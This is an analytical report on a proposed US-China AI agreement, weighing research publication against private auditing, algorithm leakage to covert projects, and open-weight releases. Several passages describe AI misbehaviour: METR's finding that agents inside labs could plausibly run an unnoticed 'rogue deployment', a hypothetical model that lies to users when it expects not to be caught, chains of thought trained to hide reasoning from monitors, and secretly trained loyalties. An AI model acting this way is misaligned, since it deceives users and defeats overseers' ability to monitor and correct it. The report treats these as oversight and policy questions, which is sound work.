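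Even if all the research were published, the two governments would have to agree on how to respond to it. Planned Obsolescence quotes the project's answer, which is that if one side dislikes something, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". If China considered Larch 2's training method dangerous and the United States didn't, anyone could read the method, and the company could keep using it while the governments argued.

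## What would the public gain from seeing the research?

If Larch 2's training method were published, many more people could join the two governments' argument about it, though publication wouldn't settle it. The AI Futures Project thinks this wider debate would lead to better rules. It also expects publication to bring more researchers into safety work, make cheating harder, expose loyalties secretly trained into models, and take power away from whoever would otherwise hold the secrets. But covert projects would get the algorithms too, and that drawback would be hard to justify if a small group of auditors could provide most of the same benefits.

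### What auditors have managed so far

The best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. When METR first tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

By 2026 METR had much better access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, and gave it private information about how the companies used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without people knowing.

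The Planned Obsolescence essay on total transparency describes what this access was like. Its author helped run the exercise and is probably Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who signed a later post on the same blog. METR had to work out its argument about risk in advance, then send the companies questions that were each obviously connected to it. It could ask whether their models reasoned in "neuralese", a form that people can't read, and all four companies said no. But detailed questions about how the companies trained their models weren't allowed. A friend of the author's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the staff whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

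Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. For months, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the material. In a separate exercise testing a company's defences from the inside, the group was a single METR employee, who spent three weeks hiding what he knew in meetings with his own manager. When METR could finally discuss the risk report with more people, they raised many points that the small group hadn't considered. This account comes from one participant, who naturally wanted more access, but it is direct evidence that a small group misses things.

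Companies have since offered better terms. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are still off limits, so METR might have trouble checking an answer about neuralese, which depends on the architecture. Other evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

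In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which it had begun before these terms. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models' scores on well-specified tests were improving about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. But according to a note at the top of the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

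Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defence that the details were commercially sensitive and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a good argument, because if METR is right about the acceleration, a covert project would like to know what caused it.

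Later that month, however, OpenAI published richer data about its own models and found only a small increase on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The two companies may really differ, or METR may have read ambiguous evidence differently from OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the missing evidence.

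Through its access, METR found something the public couldn't have. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed low catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

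Companies don't always use the control they have. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the same document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Many of METR's difficulties arose because the companies had given it access voluntarily. An agreement could give auditors a legal right to ask anything and take away the companies' right to redact. But it couldn't let auditors discuss everything with outside colleagues, because private auditing is meant to keep secrets within a small group.

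### Who can criticise a safety case?

Suppose Larch 2's company argues in its safety case that the model is safe to use for research because a second AI system would notice any attempt at sabotage. The argument depends on many smaller claims, such as that the two systems don't share blind spots. Ten auditors might overlook one of these claims. If the evidence were public, a specialist who had spent years on that question could point out a mistake in it.

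Government officials need this help because nearly all the experts with the latest information now work for the companies the officials would regulate. The officials could show that information to selected academics and rival companies. Rivals would gladly report each other's recklessness, but they would all have an interest in resisting rules for the whole industry.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that outside scientists stand to be harmed by a loss of control but gain much less than company staff from going faster. Publication would also let people judge the auditors. If an auditor announces only that a company is safe, nobody can tell whether the investigation was careful or friendly. Companies currently choose their own auditors. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for this work, but during the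 project one co-author of the November assessment received and declined a job offer from Anthropic.

Cotra wants auditors to share as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions. When METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, it explained its methods but kept its prompts and code private. She thinks careful readers could still interpret the findings about as well as she could.

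If most investigations were like this one, the public could see most of the criticism without most of the algorithms, because a log of what an agent did during an attack doesn't explain how to train the agent. But the November assessment was about how fast research was going and why, so its evidence of danger was also useful to competitors. Separating evidence of danger from information that helps competitors will be hardest for the risk that most worries the AI Futures Project, AI rapidly improving itself.

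Evidence is also useful only if people read it. The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* about regularly having to read documents like Anthropic's, which is 186 pages long. A research campus would produce far more text, and very few people could understand it. AI systems could search it, but someone would still have to decide what to look for.

### More people working on safety

If outsiders could buy time on the campus's chips, they could do safety research as well as criticise it. In 2026 only a small fraction of the people qualified to work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) can use the newest models and see the latest results. Auditors can't make up for this, because there are few of them and their job is to assess the company's work rather than do it.

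Companies could also learn from each other. Cotra often talks to company researchers who read rivals' published reports to find out how those rivals monitor their models or train them to behave. The reports usually don't include enough detail for others to copy the methods. Companies could in theory share the details privately, but Cotra says they have tried and found it very difficult, for social and legal reasons.

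Governments could get part of this benefit by licensing a few thousand vetted researchers to work inside a guarded campus. That would involve many more people than auditing does, but it would exclude anyone who failed the vetting or couldn't live nearby, and the researchers couldn't freely discuss their results outside.

### Catching cheats and hidden loyalties

A developer who wants to break the rules without being caught has to guess what inspectors will check. That might be possible with a few overworked auditors whose methods the developer knows, but it is much harder when thousands of strangers can examine the same records.

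Suppose, for illustration, that a team of auditors has a 30% chance of noticing a disguised training run, and each of 50 outside groups has a 2% chance. If the groups work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The chance is much lower if the groups all use the same method, or if the company has falsified the records they all rely on. Auditors can also walk around the building and question the staff, which outside groups can't do.

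Outsiders have a clearer advantage when a rule is vague. Many companies have said they won't put too much "training pressure" on their models' chains of thought, but nobody has defined how much is too much. A model trained to write innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing, and several companies have reported doing some of this training by accident. If the training records were public, a rival's engineers could see what Larch 2's company was doing and object the same day.

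For now, auditors often can't even check whether companies keep their own promises. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed terms with four outside organisations, including METR. The same blogger points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of their projects tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. One of the four, Apollo Research, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

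A company could also train Larch 2 to favour its owners, or a politician, without telling users. Publication would leave a record of how the company trained the model. If the model later behaved suspiciously, people could search that record for the cause. Auditors might miss a bias they share. If American companies gave their models a political slant that the American government liked, the government's auditors might not object, and the Chinese auditors might be too busy to notice.

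But a loyalty can be hidden in the training data, and Plan A keeps much of that data where nobody can read it directly. Auditors from two rival governments, if allowed to read all of it, might be better than the public at finding a hidden loyalty, because each side would have a strong reason to look for loyalty to the other.

Publication also limits the power of companies and governments in ways that auditors can't. If only Larch 2's company knows how to build such a model, customers and governments have no alternative. Published algorithms help other companies and countries catch up, so that people who distrust one company's model can use another's. Publication also makes it easier to judge regulators. If a government punishes a company and the company complains of political bias, a court or newspaper could use the public records to check whether the punishment was fair. Auditors who work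 for that government can't offer the same reassurance.

These benefits apply only to power that comes from secret knowledge. A company with most of the chips and the only copies of Larch 2's weights would still be very powerful, even if everyone knew how it had trained the model.

### Would companies stop racing for better algorithms?

The AI Futures Project also claims that publication would take away companies' reason to race. Its main example is neuralese, AI reasoning that humans can't read. Many researchers think readable reasoning helps safety, but each company has a reason to study neuralese in case a rival gets there first. If all research were public, each company could see that nobody was seriously trying to develop it, and a company that did try would have to share any advantage immediately. Under private auditing, the company could keep its advantage, which would give it a reason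 to persuade the auditors that neuralese is safer than it sounds.

Suppose, for example, that a research project costs $100 million and finds a method that saves each of five equal companies $60 million in compute. If the company that finds the method keeps it secret, it saves $60 million and might also win $90 million of business from its rivals, which would bring the project's profit to $50 million. If the company has to publish, it saves $60 million but wins no extra business, so the project would lose $40 million. The company wouldn't fund it, even though the method would have saved the industry $300 million.

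Economists call published research a public good because one company can use it without leaving less for others, and the discoverer can't charge them for it. Private companies invest too little in public goods, and governments usually try to correct this with patents or research grants. Plan A's designers welcome the lower investment because they want algorithms to improve more slowly.

The effect is weaker for very large companies. A method that cut 1% from OpenAI's $50 billion of compute commitments for 2026 would save the company $500 million even if every rival copied the method, so spending a few hundred million dollars to find it would still make sense.

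Publication would shorten leads but not eliminate them, so being first would still be worth something. If rivals need a month to adapt Larch 2's training method to their own systems, Larch 2 will be ready a month before theirs. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, a small lead can quickly become overwhelming, as Planned Obsolescence notes in another context.

People also make discoveries for other reasons, as when university scientists compete to publish first even though they usually can't own the result. A critic who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that most progress in AI has come from researchers giving their ideas away. His main example is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers described in a freely available paper and that OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on. He thinks idealism encourages researchers to share. If he is right,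 publication could speed up progress even while companies spent less, because every researcher could build on everyone else's work.

It is hard to say which effect would be larger. The history of the transformer shows that published ideas can spread very productively, but not how much companies would have spent on research if they had been required to publish all of it. The AI Futures Project treats the change in incentives only as a second layer of defence, behind Plan A's direct limits on algorithmic progress. Without those limits, publication might well speed up the race, and it could also make the race more dangerous by narrowing the leader's lead, as in the Armstrong model.

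Companies would also move their spending to whatever their rivals couldn't copy, which under Plan A includes chips, customers and much of the training data. The shift towards private data would be awkward because outsiders can see less of the data than of any other part of training.

The public-goods problem also applies to safety research. If Larch 2's company invents a better way to monitor its model, rivals can copy that too, so the company can't use the invention to attract cautious customers. Publication would spread existing safety methods but weaken the commercial reason to pay for new ones. Governments could compensate by funding safety research or requiring companies to do it.

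### Tests that companies would rather not run

Total transparency might also lead companies to stop looking for problems in their models. Suppose an engineer suspects that Larch 2 lies to users when it predicts it won't be caught. With private auditing, she can test for this and show the result to a few auditors. But if competitors' sales teams could have the result the same day, her manager might suggest a different test that Larch 2 is likely to pass. The AI Futures Project lists this "safety theater" among the main disadvantages of its own proposal.

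Outsiders could buy chip time and run the test themselves, but they might not share the engineer's suspicion, which came from working with the model every day.

Some companies do publish unflattering facts. The blogger who complained about the length of Anthropic's August risk report was still pleasantly surprised that it disclosed alarming information the company hadn't been obliged to share, assuming, he added, that Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst. Anthropic also chose what to include and how to explain it. A company would have no such control over raw records, so its willingness to publish a report is only weak evidence that it would keep running embarrassing tests in public.

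An agreement could require every company to run the same standard tests, so that running one wouldn't look like an admission of guilt. But the standard tests wouldn't include the engineer's test if she was the first person to think of it.

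## How much would published algorithms help a covert project?

A covert project can read anything the public can read about Larch 2. But some of Larch 2's algorithms would leak under almost any rules, because ideas are hard to keep secret. The harm from publication is therefore only the extra help it gives a covert project beyond what leaks would have provided.

### How algorithms leak without publication

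Researchers who remember what worked often change jobs. They can pass on that knowledge without stealing anything or wanting to help a rival, by answering when new colleagues ask what they would try first.

Spies want the same knowledge. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), security at the leading American AI companies is far too weak to protect them from a hostile state that made them a priority, and the Chinese government exploits people's family and financial ties. OECD's *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025), an AI-generated news summary, mentions past attacks involving the intellectual property in AI models. Outsiders can hardly tell how much spies have obtained, because victims may not notice a theft and successful thieves won't publish what they took.

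Companies have also published a lot about their methods. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail in 2020, and in 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's ability to its size, data and compute. Companies have since become more secretive, and the article urges them to publish such details again.

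Competitors can learn from a product even if its maker publishes nothing. They can see what is possible and train their own models on the product's answers, as Anthropic says MiniMax did with Claude's. This can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of a model called BERT with about 3% of BERT's training compute. But DistilBERT's makers had access to BERT itself, and a covert project that saw only a model's answers might do worse.

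The clearest documented case of algorithms spreading is a legal one. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 17 innovations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used in pre-training DeepSeek-V3, one of the most capable open models of its day. DeepSeek developed five of them and took the other 12 from outside. Barnett worked from published papers, so his count couldn't include anything that DeepSeek learned from new employees or spies.

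Within months and with less training compute, DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek may have learned from papers, from observing o1, or from its own experiments. A covert project could learn in all of these ways too.

### How much would leak under each set of rules?

The AI Futures Project guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. It calls these guesses very rough, says its staff aren't security experts, and would like security experts to make better ones. It would especially like forecasts of how long leaks would take, since a method is worth much less to a covert project if it arrives three years late than if it arrives the same day.

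If these guesses are right, publication causes much less of the leakage than it first appears to. Moving from filtered to total transparency would add 20 percentage points. The other 47 would leak even with filtering, and the governments could prevent most of that only by isolating the researchers.

According to the AI Futures Project, publishing nearly everything would leak only two thirds of the progress because a covert project couldn't obtain or use the rest. A short paper can describe a new architecture or a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training), but it can't contain a huge library of practice tasks for training AI agents, and Plan A would keep much of the training data secret. Software that engineers have tuned to one kind of chip may be little use on another. Some methods also help only in very large training runs, which a covert project couldn't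 carry out.

A cheap copy of an old model gives some idea of how large these categories are. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a small program called nanochat could train a model that did as well on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a saving of about 600 times. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests this breakdown:

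| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software tuned to the particular chips and training set-up | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

The last three factors multiply to 100. A reader who got the learning algorithms and the tuned software, but not the data, would gain a factor of 12.5. Because these savings multiply, it makes sense to count them in doublings. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings and a factor of 12.5 is 3.6, so the reader would get 55% of the progress. The learning algorithms alone would give 35%. 67% is therefore plausible if companies also had to publish part of their data. Byrnes says he is no expert on training these models and offers the breakdown only as a sanity check.

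*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that better training data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested a similar idea by separating improvements in models from improvements in data between 2019 and 2025. The older data consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newer data came from scrapes of the whole internet, and its makers had trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. Better data produced most of the gain, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models was unimportant.

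This helps Plan A only where the data is still private. The newer datasets in that experiment are open, so a covert project can already download them. Locking up data would mainly protect what companies produce from now on, such as the material written by human experts, on which they spend billions of dollars a year.

### Do better algorithms need more chips?

If better algorithms worked only on enormous numbers of chips, governments could publish them without helping a covert project much. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this was partly true of past progress. They took an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

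Researchers first trained small models, swapped out modern components one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same score. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the tested changes together, including the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

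Then they trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. The transformer had a 7.9-fold advantage at an easy target and a 29-fold advantage at a harder one. When they extended this trend to a typical large training run of 2023, switching to an early form of transformer gave a 352-fold gain. Changing how developers divide compute between bigger models and more data, based on Google's 2022 scaling laws, gave another 3.7-fold gain. Everything else they included gave a further 2.6-fold gain.

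Together, these factors multiply to a total gain of roughly 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times per year. Measured in doublings, 88% of the progress came from the two changes whose benefits grow with scale. On a small training run, the whole decade of progress might yield a gain of only about 20 times.

The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI objects that their method extrapolates from tiny experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger. They acknowledge that their totals are sensitive to small errors in the LSTM trend. They also did no experiments on data or post-training, and their study stops in 2023.

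The covert project that the AI Futures Project has in mind has computing power equal to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The typical large training run of 2023 took about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ a second, so 500,000 of them at full speed would finish that run in 26 seconds. Such a project could get the full benefit of every method in the study. The only methods it couldn't exploit would be new ones that help only at much larger scales. A small laboratory may be more limited. A commenter on *AI 2040* argues that one is unlikely to stumble on a low-compute route to superintelligence, because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

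Barnett studied how much compute researchers need to invent a method, not how much they need to benefit from it. He took 36 pre-training innovations from DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with eight H100s. A quarter took negligible compute, because they were more efficient ways to do the same mathematics and needed only a brief test.

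These figures exclude failed experiments, later tests on larger models, and anything closed companies kept secret. The amount of hardware used to develop a typical innovation has also roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which would be too many for most universities but only one five-hundredth of the covert project's supply.

The transformer fits both sets of findings. Its inventors trained all their models on machines with eight chips much weaker than the H100, but its advantage became enormous only when companies scaled the design up. A limit on compute might therefore do little to stop people from inventing such a method but still deny them most of its benefit. It could also keep them from recognizing the discovery because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, a method that works very well at large scale may look unremarkable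 in a small test, or even worse than the method it would replace.

This supports the part of Plan A that steers companies towards methods that depend on scale, private data or special hardware. If Larch 2's new method helps only on 50 million chips, a covert project with 500,000 would gain little from reading about it. But the governments would have to choose these methods deliberately, and researchers can't always tell in advance how a method will scale.

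### How fast do algorithms improve?

A covert project that receives two thirds of all progress is much more worrying if progress is fast, but nobody knows the rate precisely. The estimates Epoch AI collected for pre-training range from 1.1 times a year (almost no progress) to 300 times a year when their margins of error are included.

One way to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress is to choose a level of ability and measure how much less compute each new model needs to reach it. The trend line then rests on a handful of models, so one unusual model can change the answer drastically. Another way is to fit a statistical model to hundreds of systems. That requires assumptions, such as that every company's methods are equally good at any one time, which is clearly false. Dropping this assumption might lower one well-known estimate of the rate by as much as a factor of nine.

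Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year. The Epoch AI article gives a guess of 10 times once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It adds that this guess might change from day to day.

The rate also depends on what researchers compare the new models with. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same design. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, but it doesn't grow at all when compared with ordinary transformers. A covert project has had the transformer for years, so the comparison with ordinary transformers is a better guide to what newly published research would add. Byrnes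 thinks that, apart from the transformer and its correct scaling, better core learning algorithms have probably improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. This figure excludes gains from data, longer inputs and post-training.

### A worked example

Plan A assumes the world will have 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, with about half of them doing AI research and development. That gives the open researchers about 100 million, 200 times the 500,000 that the covert project has in this example.

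Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose efficiency triples each year. After five years it has risen by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, which is 7.9 doublings. If the covert project gets 67% of those doublings, or 5.3, its algorithms become about 40 times more efficient. In general, if efficiency grows by a factor of g each year and the project gets a share s of the doublings, its efficiency grows by a factor of g^(5s) over five years.

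| Yearly growth in efficiency | Total transparency (67% leaks) | Filtered transparency (47%) | Algorithmic security (14%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.9 times | 2.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 2.1 times | 12 times | 5.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 40 times | 13 times | 2.2 times |
| 10 times | 2,200 times | 220 times | 5 times |

If published algorithms became 40 times more efficient, a covert project with 500,000 chips could do work that would have taken 20 million chips at the start. That is still only a fifth of the 100 million chips the open researchers started with. With algorithmic security, the covert project's chips would do the work of about 1.1 million.

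The table shows why Plan A's designers want algorithms to improve slowly. If the governments publish everything but hold growth to 1.5 times a year, the covert project gains a factor of 3.9. If they filter the research but let growth continue at 3 times a year, the project gains a factor of 13. But to match algorithmic security with growth at 3 times a year, governments that publish everything would have to hold growth to about 1.26 times a year, while every researcher in the world could read the newest ideas.

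The covert project wouldn't overtake anyone in this example. While it became 40 times more efficient, the open researchers became 243 times more efficient and probably bought more chips, so their lead in effective compute grew from 200 times to at least 1,200 times. Publication therefore looks fairly safe if the danger is that a cheat pulls ahead. But Plan A also stops the open researchers from building the most dangerous systems. If a particular level of ability is dangerous no matter who has it, a covert project could reach it while the open researchers were obeying the rules, and published algorithms would get it there sooner.

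The example depends heavily on its assumptions. The AI Futures Project's percentages could mean something other than a share of the doublings, and taking 14% of 243 directly would give a gain of 34 times instead of 2.2. If everything arrived a year late, the gain under total transparency at 3 times a year would be about 19 times after five years, not 40. The covert project could also steal or download a model's weights and skip much of the work.

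### Could it make its own discoveries?

The example also leaves out any research by the covert project. According to Barnett's figures, the project would have enough chips to invent many new methods. How quickly it could invent them depends on whether research is limited mainly by chips or by people.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that chips are the limit. In their model, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and A grows over time t according to

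dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent λ determines how much extra experiments help, and β determines how quickly ideas become harder to find. If two projects have equally good algorithms but one has 200 times less compute for experiments, its algorithms improve 200^λ times more slowly, which is 200 times if λ is 1 and about 14 times if λ is 0.5.

In the long run, the percentage growth of A is λ/β times the percentage growth of E. A covert project that can't get more chips would keep making discoveries, but A's growth rate would fall towards zero, and the project would depend more and more on what it learned from outside.

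This helps explain why the Chinese covert project in the Plan A scenario needs more than ten years to build superintelligence. One reader found this puzzling, having calculated that the agreement takes full effect about a year before a race would have produced superintelligence. The AI Futures Project replied that compute drives progress and the covert project has very little of it.

The model could be badly wrong once AI systems can do research, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that more or better researchers cannot make up for a shortage of chips. If AI systems designed much more informative experiments, a covert project might speed up its progress without new hardware. Epoch AI considers such runaway progress plausible but uncertain. If it is possible, published algorithms would do most of their harm early, by helping the covert project build its first AI systems that are good at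 research, after which it might not need anyone else's work.

### Would inspectors find it first?

Half a million chips are hard to hide, and the covert project has to keep them hidden until its work is done. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China started diverting chips a year before the agreement, and both China and the United States acted competently, China could probably obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. At one stage, its median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. With that many chips, the gap in the example would be about 67-fold instead of 200-fold.

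To see how publication affects detection, suppose the covert project must become 200 times more efficient to match the effective compute that the open researchers started with, and inspectors have a 10% chance of finding it each year. These numbers are again only illustrative.

| Rules and yearly growth in efficiency | Years needed | Chance of staying hidden that long |
|---|---|---|
| Total transparency, 3 times | 7 | 47% |
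| Filtered transparency, 3 times | 10 | 34% |
| Algorithmic security, 3 times | 34 | 3% |
| Total transparency, 1.5 times | 20 | 13% |

Publication helps the covert project here by giving inspectors less time to detect it. Filtering the research lowers the project's chance of success from 47% to 34%, while publishing everything and slowing progress lowers it to 13%. Better inspections would reduce the chance of success under any of the rules. If the yearly chance of detection were 20%, the 47% figure would fall to about 20%.

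The AI Futures Project thinks that inspectors would very likely find a covert project of this size even with existing technology, though it is less sure of this than of its predictions for later years. In its scenario, lie detectors and privacy-preserving verification improve so much by 2040 that both governments are very confident there are no covert projects. These predictions concern equipment that engineers are still developing. If the predictions are right, slow progress gives inspections time to improve.

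### What if a new method hardly needs chips?

All these calculations assume that a covert project has to make up for a shortage of chips. Byrnes expects that the methods behind today's language models will eventually be replaced by a different kind of AI, which could learn to match humans with very little compute and without relying on training data for its abilities. He has written that once researchers know how to build it, tens of thousands of groups could probably train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks researchers would reach it mainly by playing with toy models and publishing the results.

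A comparison with the human brain suggests that today's learning methods may be far from the best possible. A reader of the AI Futures Project's work estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do. If someone found a learning method as efficient as the brain's and ran it 100 times faster on 100 chips, the resulting system could gain 25 years of experience in three months. However, estimates of the brain's computation are very uncertain, and a newborn brain already contains the results of a long evolution.

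If Byrnes is right, the difference between 67% and 47% hardly matters. A covert project would need to obtain only one method, and a 200-fold gap in chips wouldn't stop the project from using it. Counting chips wouldn't help much either, because inspectors who can find 500,000 missing chips may never notice that 100 are missing.

The history of language models provides some evidence against Byrnes. The most valuable invention that Gundlach and colleagues studied became more valuable with more compute, and a method that made chips nearly irrelevant would break that pattern. Byrnes replies that the pattern is specific to language models and needn't apply to whatever replaces them. He also thinks that people working on an approach quickly get close to the best efficiency it allows, so a very large gain would have to come from a new approach. We can't tell from the past record how likely that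 is. Barnett's figures are more favourable to Byrnes, since they show that small experiments have often been enough to make useful discoveries.

Plan A has only a partial answer. It concedes that a new kind of AI, once discovered, would quickly reach any covert projects and that nobody could undo this. It tries to make the discovery less likely by removing the profit from it and by an agreed ban on dangerous lines of research. But its rules apply mostly to work that uses very large numbers of chips, so a professor with eight chips could publish the discovery before either government had read the paper.

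One critic of Plan A would therefore restrict publication, with criminal penalties, and let Chinese and American officials monitor each other's laboratories. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know about the discovery, and that each could use it secretly in a data centre too small for the other to find.

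## What does releasing model weights add, for good and for harm?

A covert project that reads Larch 2's published method still has to train a model. If the company also released the weights, the project could skip that step, and people who could never have trained such a model could use it too.

### What a download gives

DeepSeek released V4-Pro with open weights in April 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A university with 100 H100s running at full speed would need more than three years to repeat the training, even if DeepSeek gave it the complete recipe and all the data. With the weights, the university can use the model without training it again.

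The covert project in the last section, with its 500,000 H100s, could do that training run in about six hours, so downloading V4-Pro would save it very little compute, though downloading a larger model would save more. The project would mainly want the weights for what published research leaves out. Plan A would keep much of the training data private, but a model's weights contain what it learned from that data. The project could also use the model to write training examples for its own systems. If Larch 2 were good at AI research, the project could run thousands of copies without anyone outside knowing what it asked them to do.

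Anyone who runs a model without a hosting company needs their own chips, and the largest models need many. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. The weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests running the model on at least 64 AI chips. Mozilla describes the model as open, but says most people who have the weights can't run it.

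People who lack the hardware to run a large open-weight model can still use it, because any company with enough chips can download the weights and sell access. A customer turned away by one host can try another. Smaller models also catch up. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer hardware in August 2025 matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

The holder can also retrain the model, for example to handle a minority language or a company's own software. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training this way, and standard tests often missed the change.

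Someone who downloads a model may also get a copy that a stranger has altered. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn about this in a joint paper described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They recommend digital signatures, which let a user check that the file is the one the developer published. Testing cannot establish this, because it shows only how a model behaves on the tests.

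### Why a release is permanent

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that releasing a model with dangerous abilities creates a lasting risk of misuse, because nobody can take back published weights.

Hosted models aren't safe from misuse either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways past the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix those faults for every user. If Larch 2's company discovered a fault a month after releasing the weights, it could publish a corrected version, but anyone who preferred the faulty one could keep using it.

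The company therefore has to think about everything people might do with Larch 2 for years to come, including with tools nobody has built yet. Many users want open weights for the same reason, since no company can change or discontinue the copy they depend on.

### How far behind are open models?

The danger of a release depends partly on how close open models are to the best closed ones, which researchers have measured in several ways. Epoch AI combined scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one index. AISI compared models' skill at cyberattacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* did too, using a cyber version of Epoch's index. Mozilla used METR's measure, the length of task a model can complete half the time. *How far behind are open models?* used private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

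| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks | Nearly 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks combined | 6–7 months |
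| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Epoch's figure is an average over the first five months of 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The stricter test requires the open model to score higher than the closed one. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April. GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on the stricter test. But its score has a wide margin of error, from about 148 to 159, so Epoch's looser test can still count it as level with a model that scored slightly higher.

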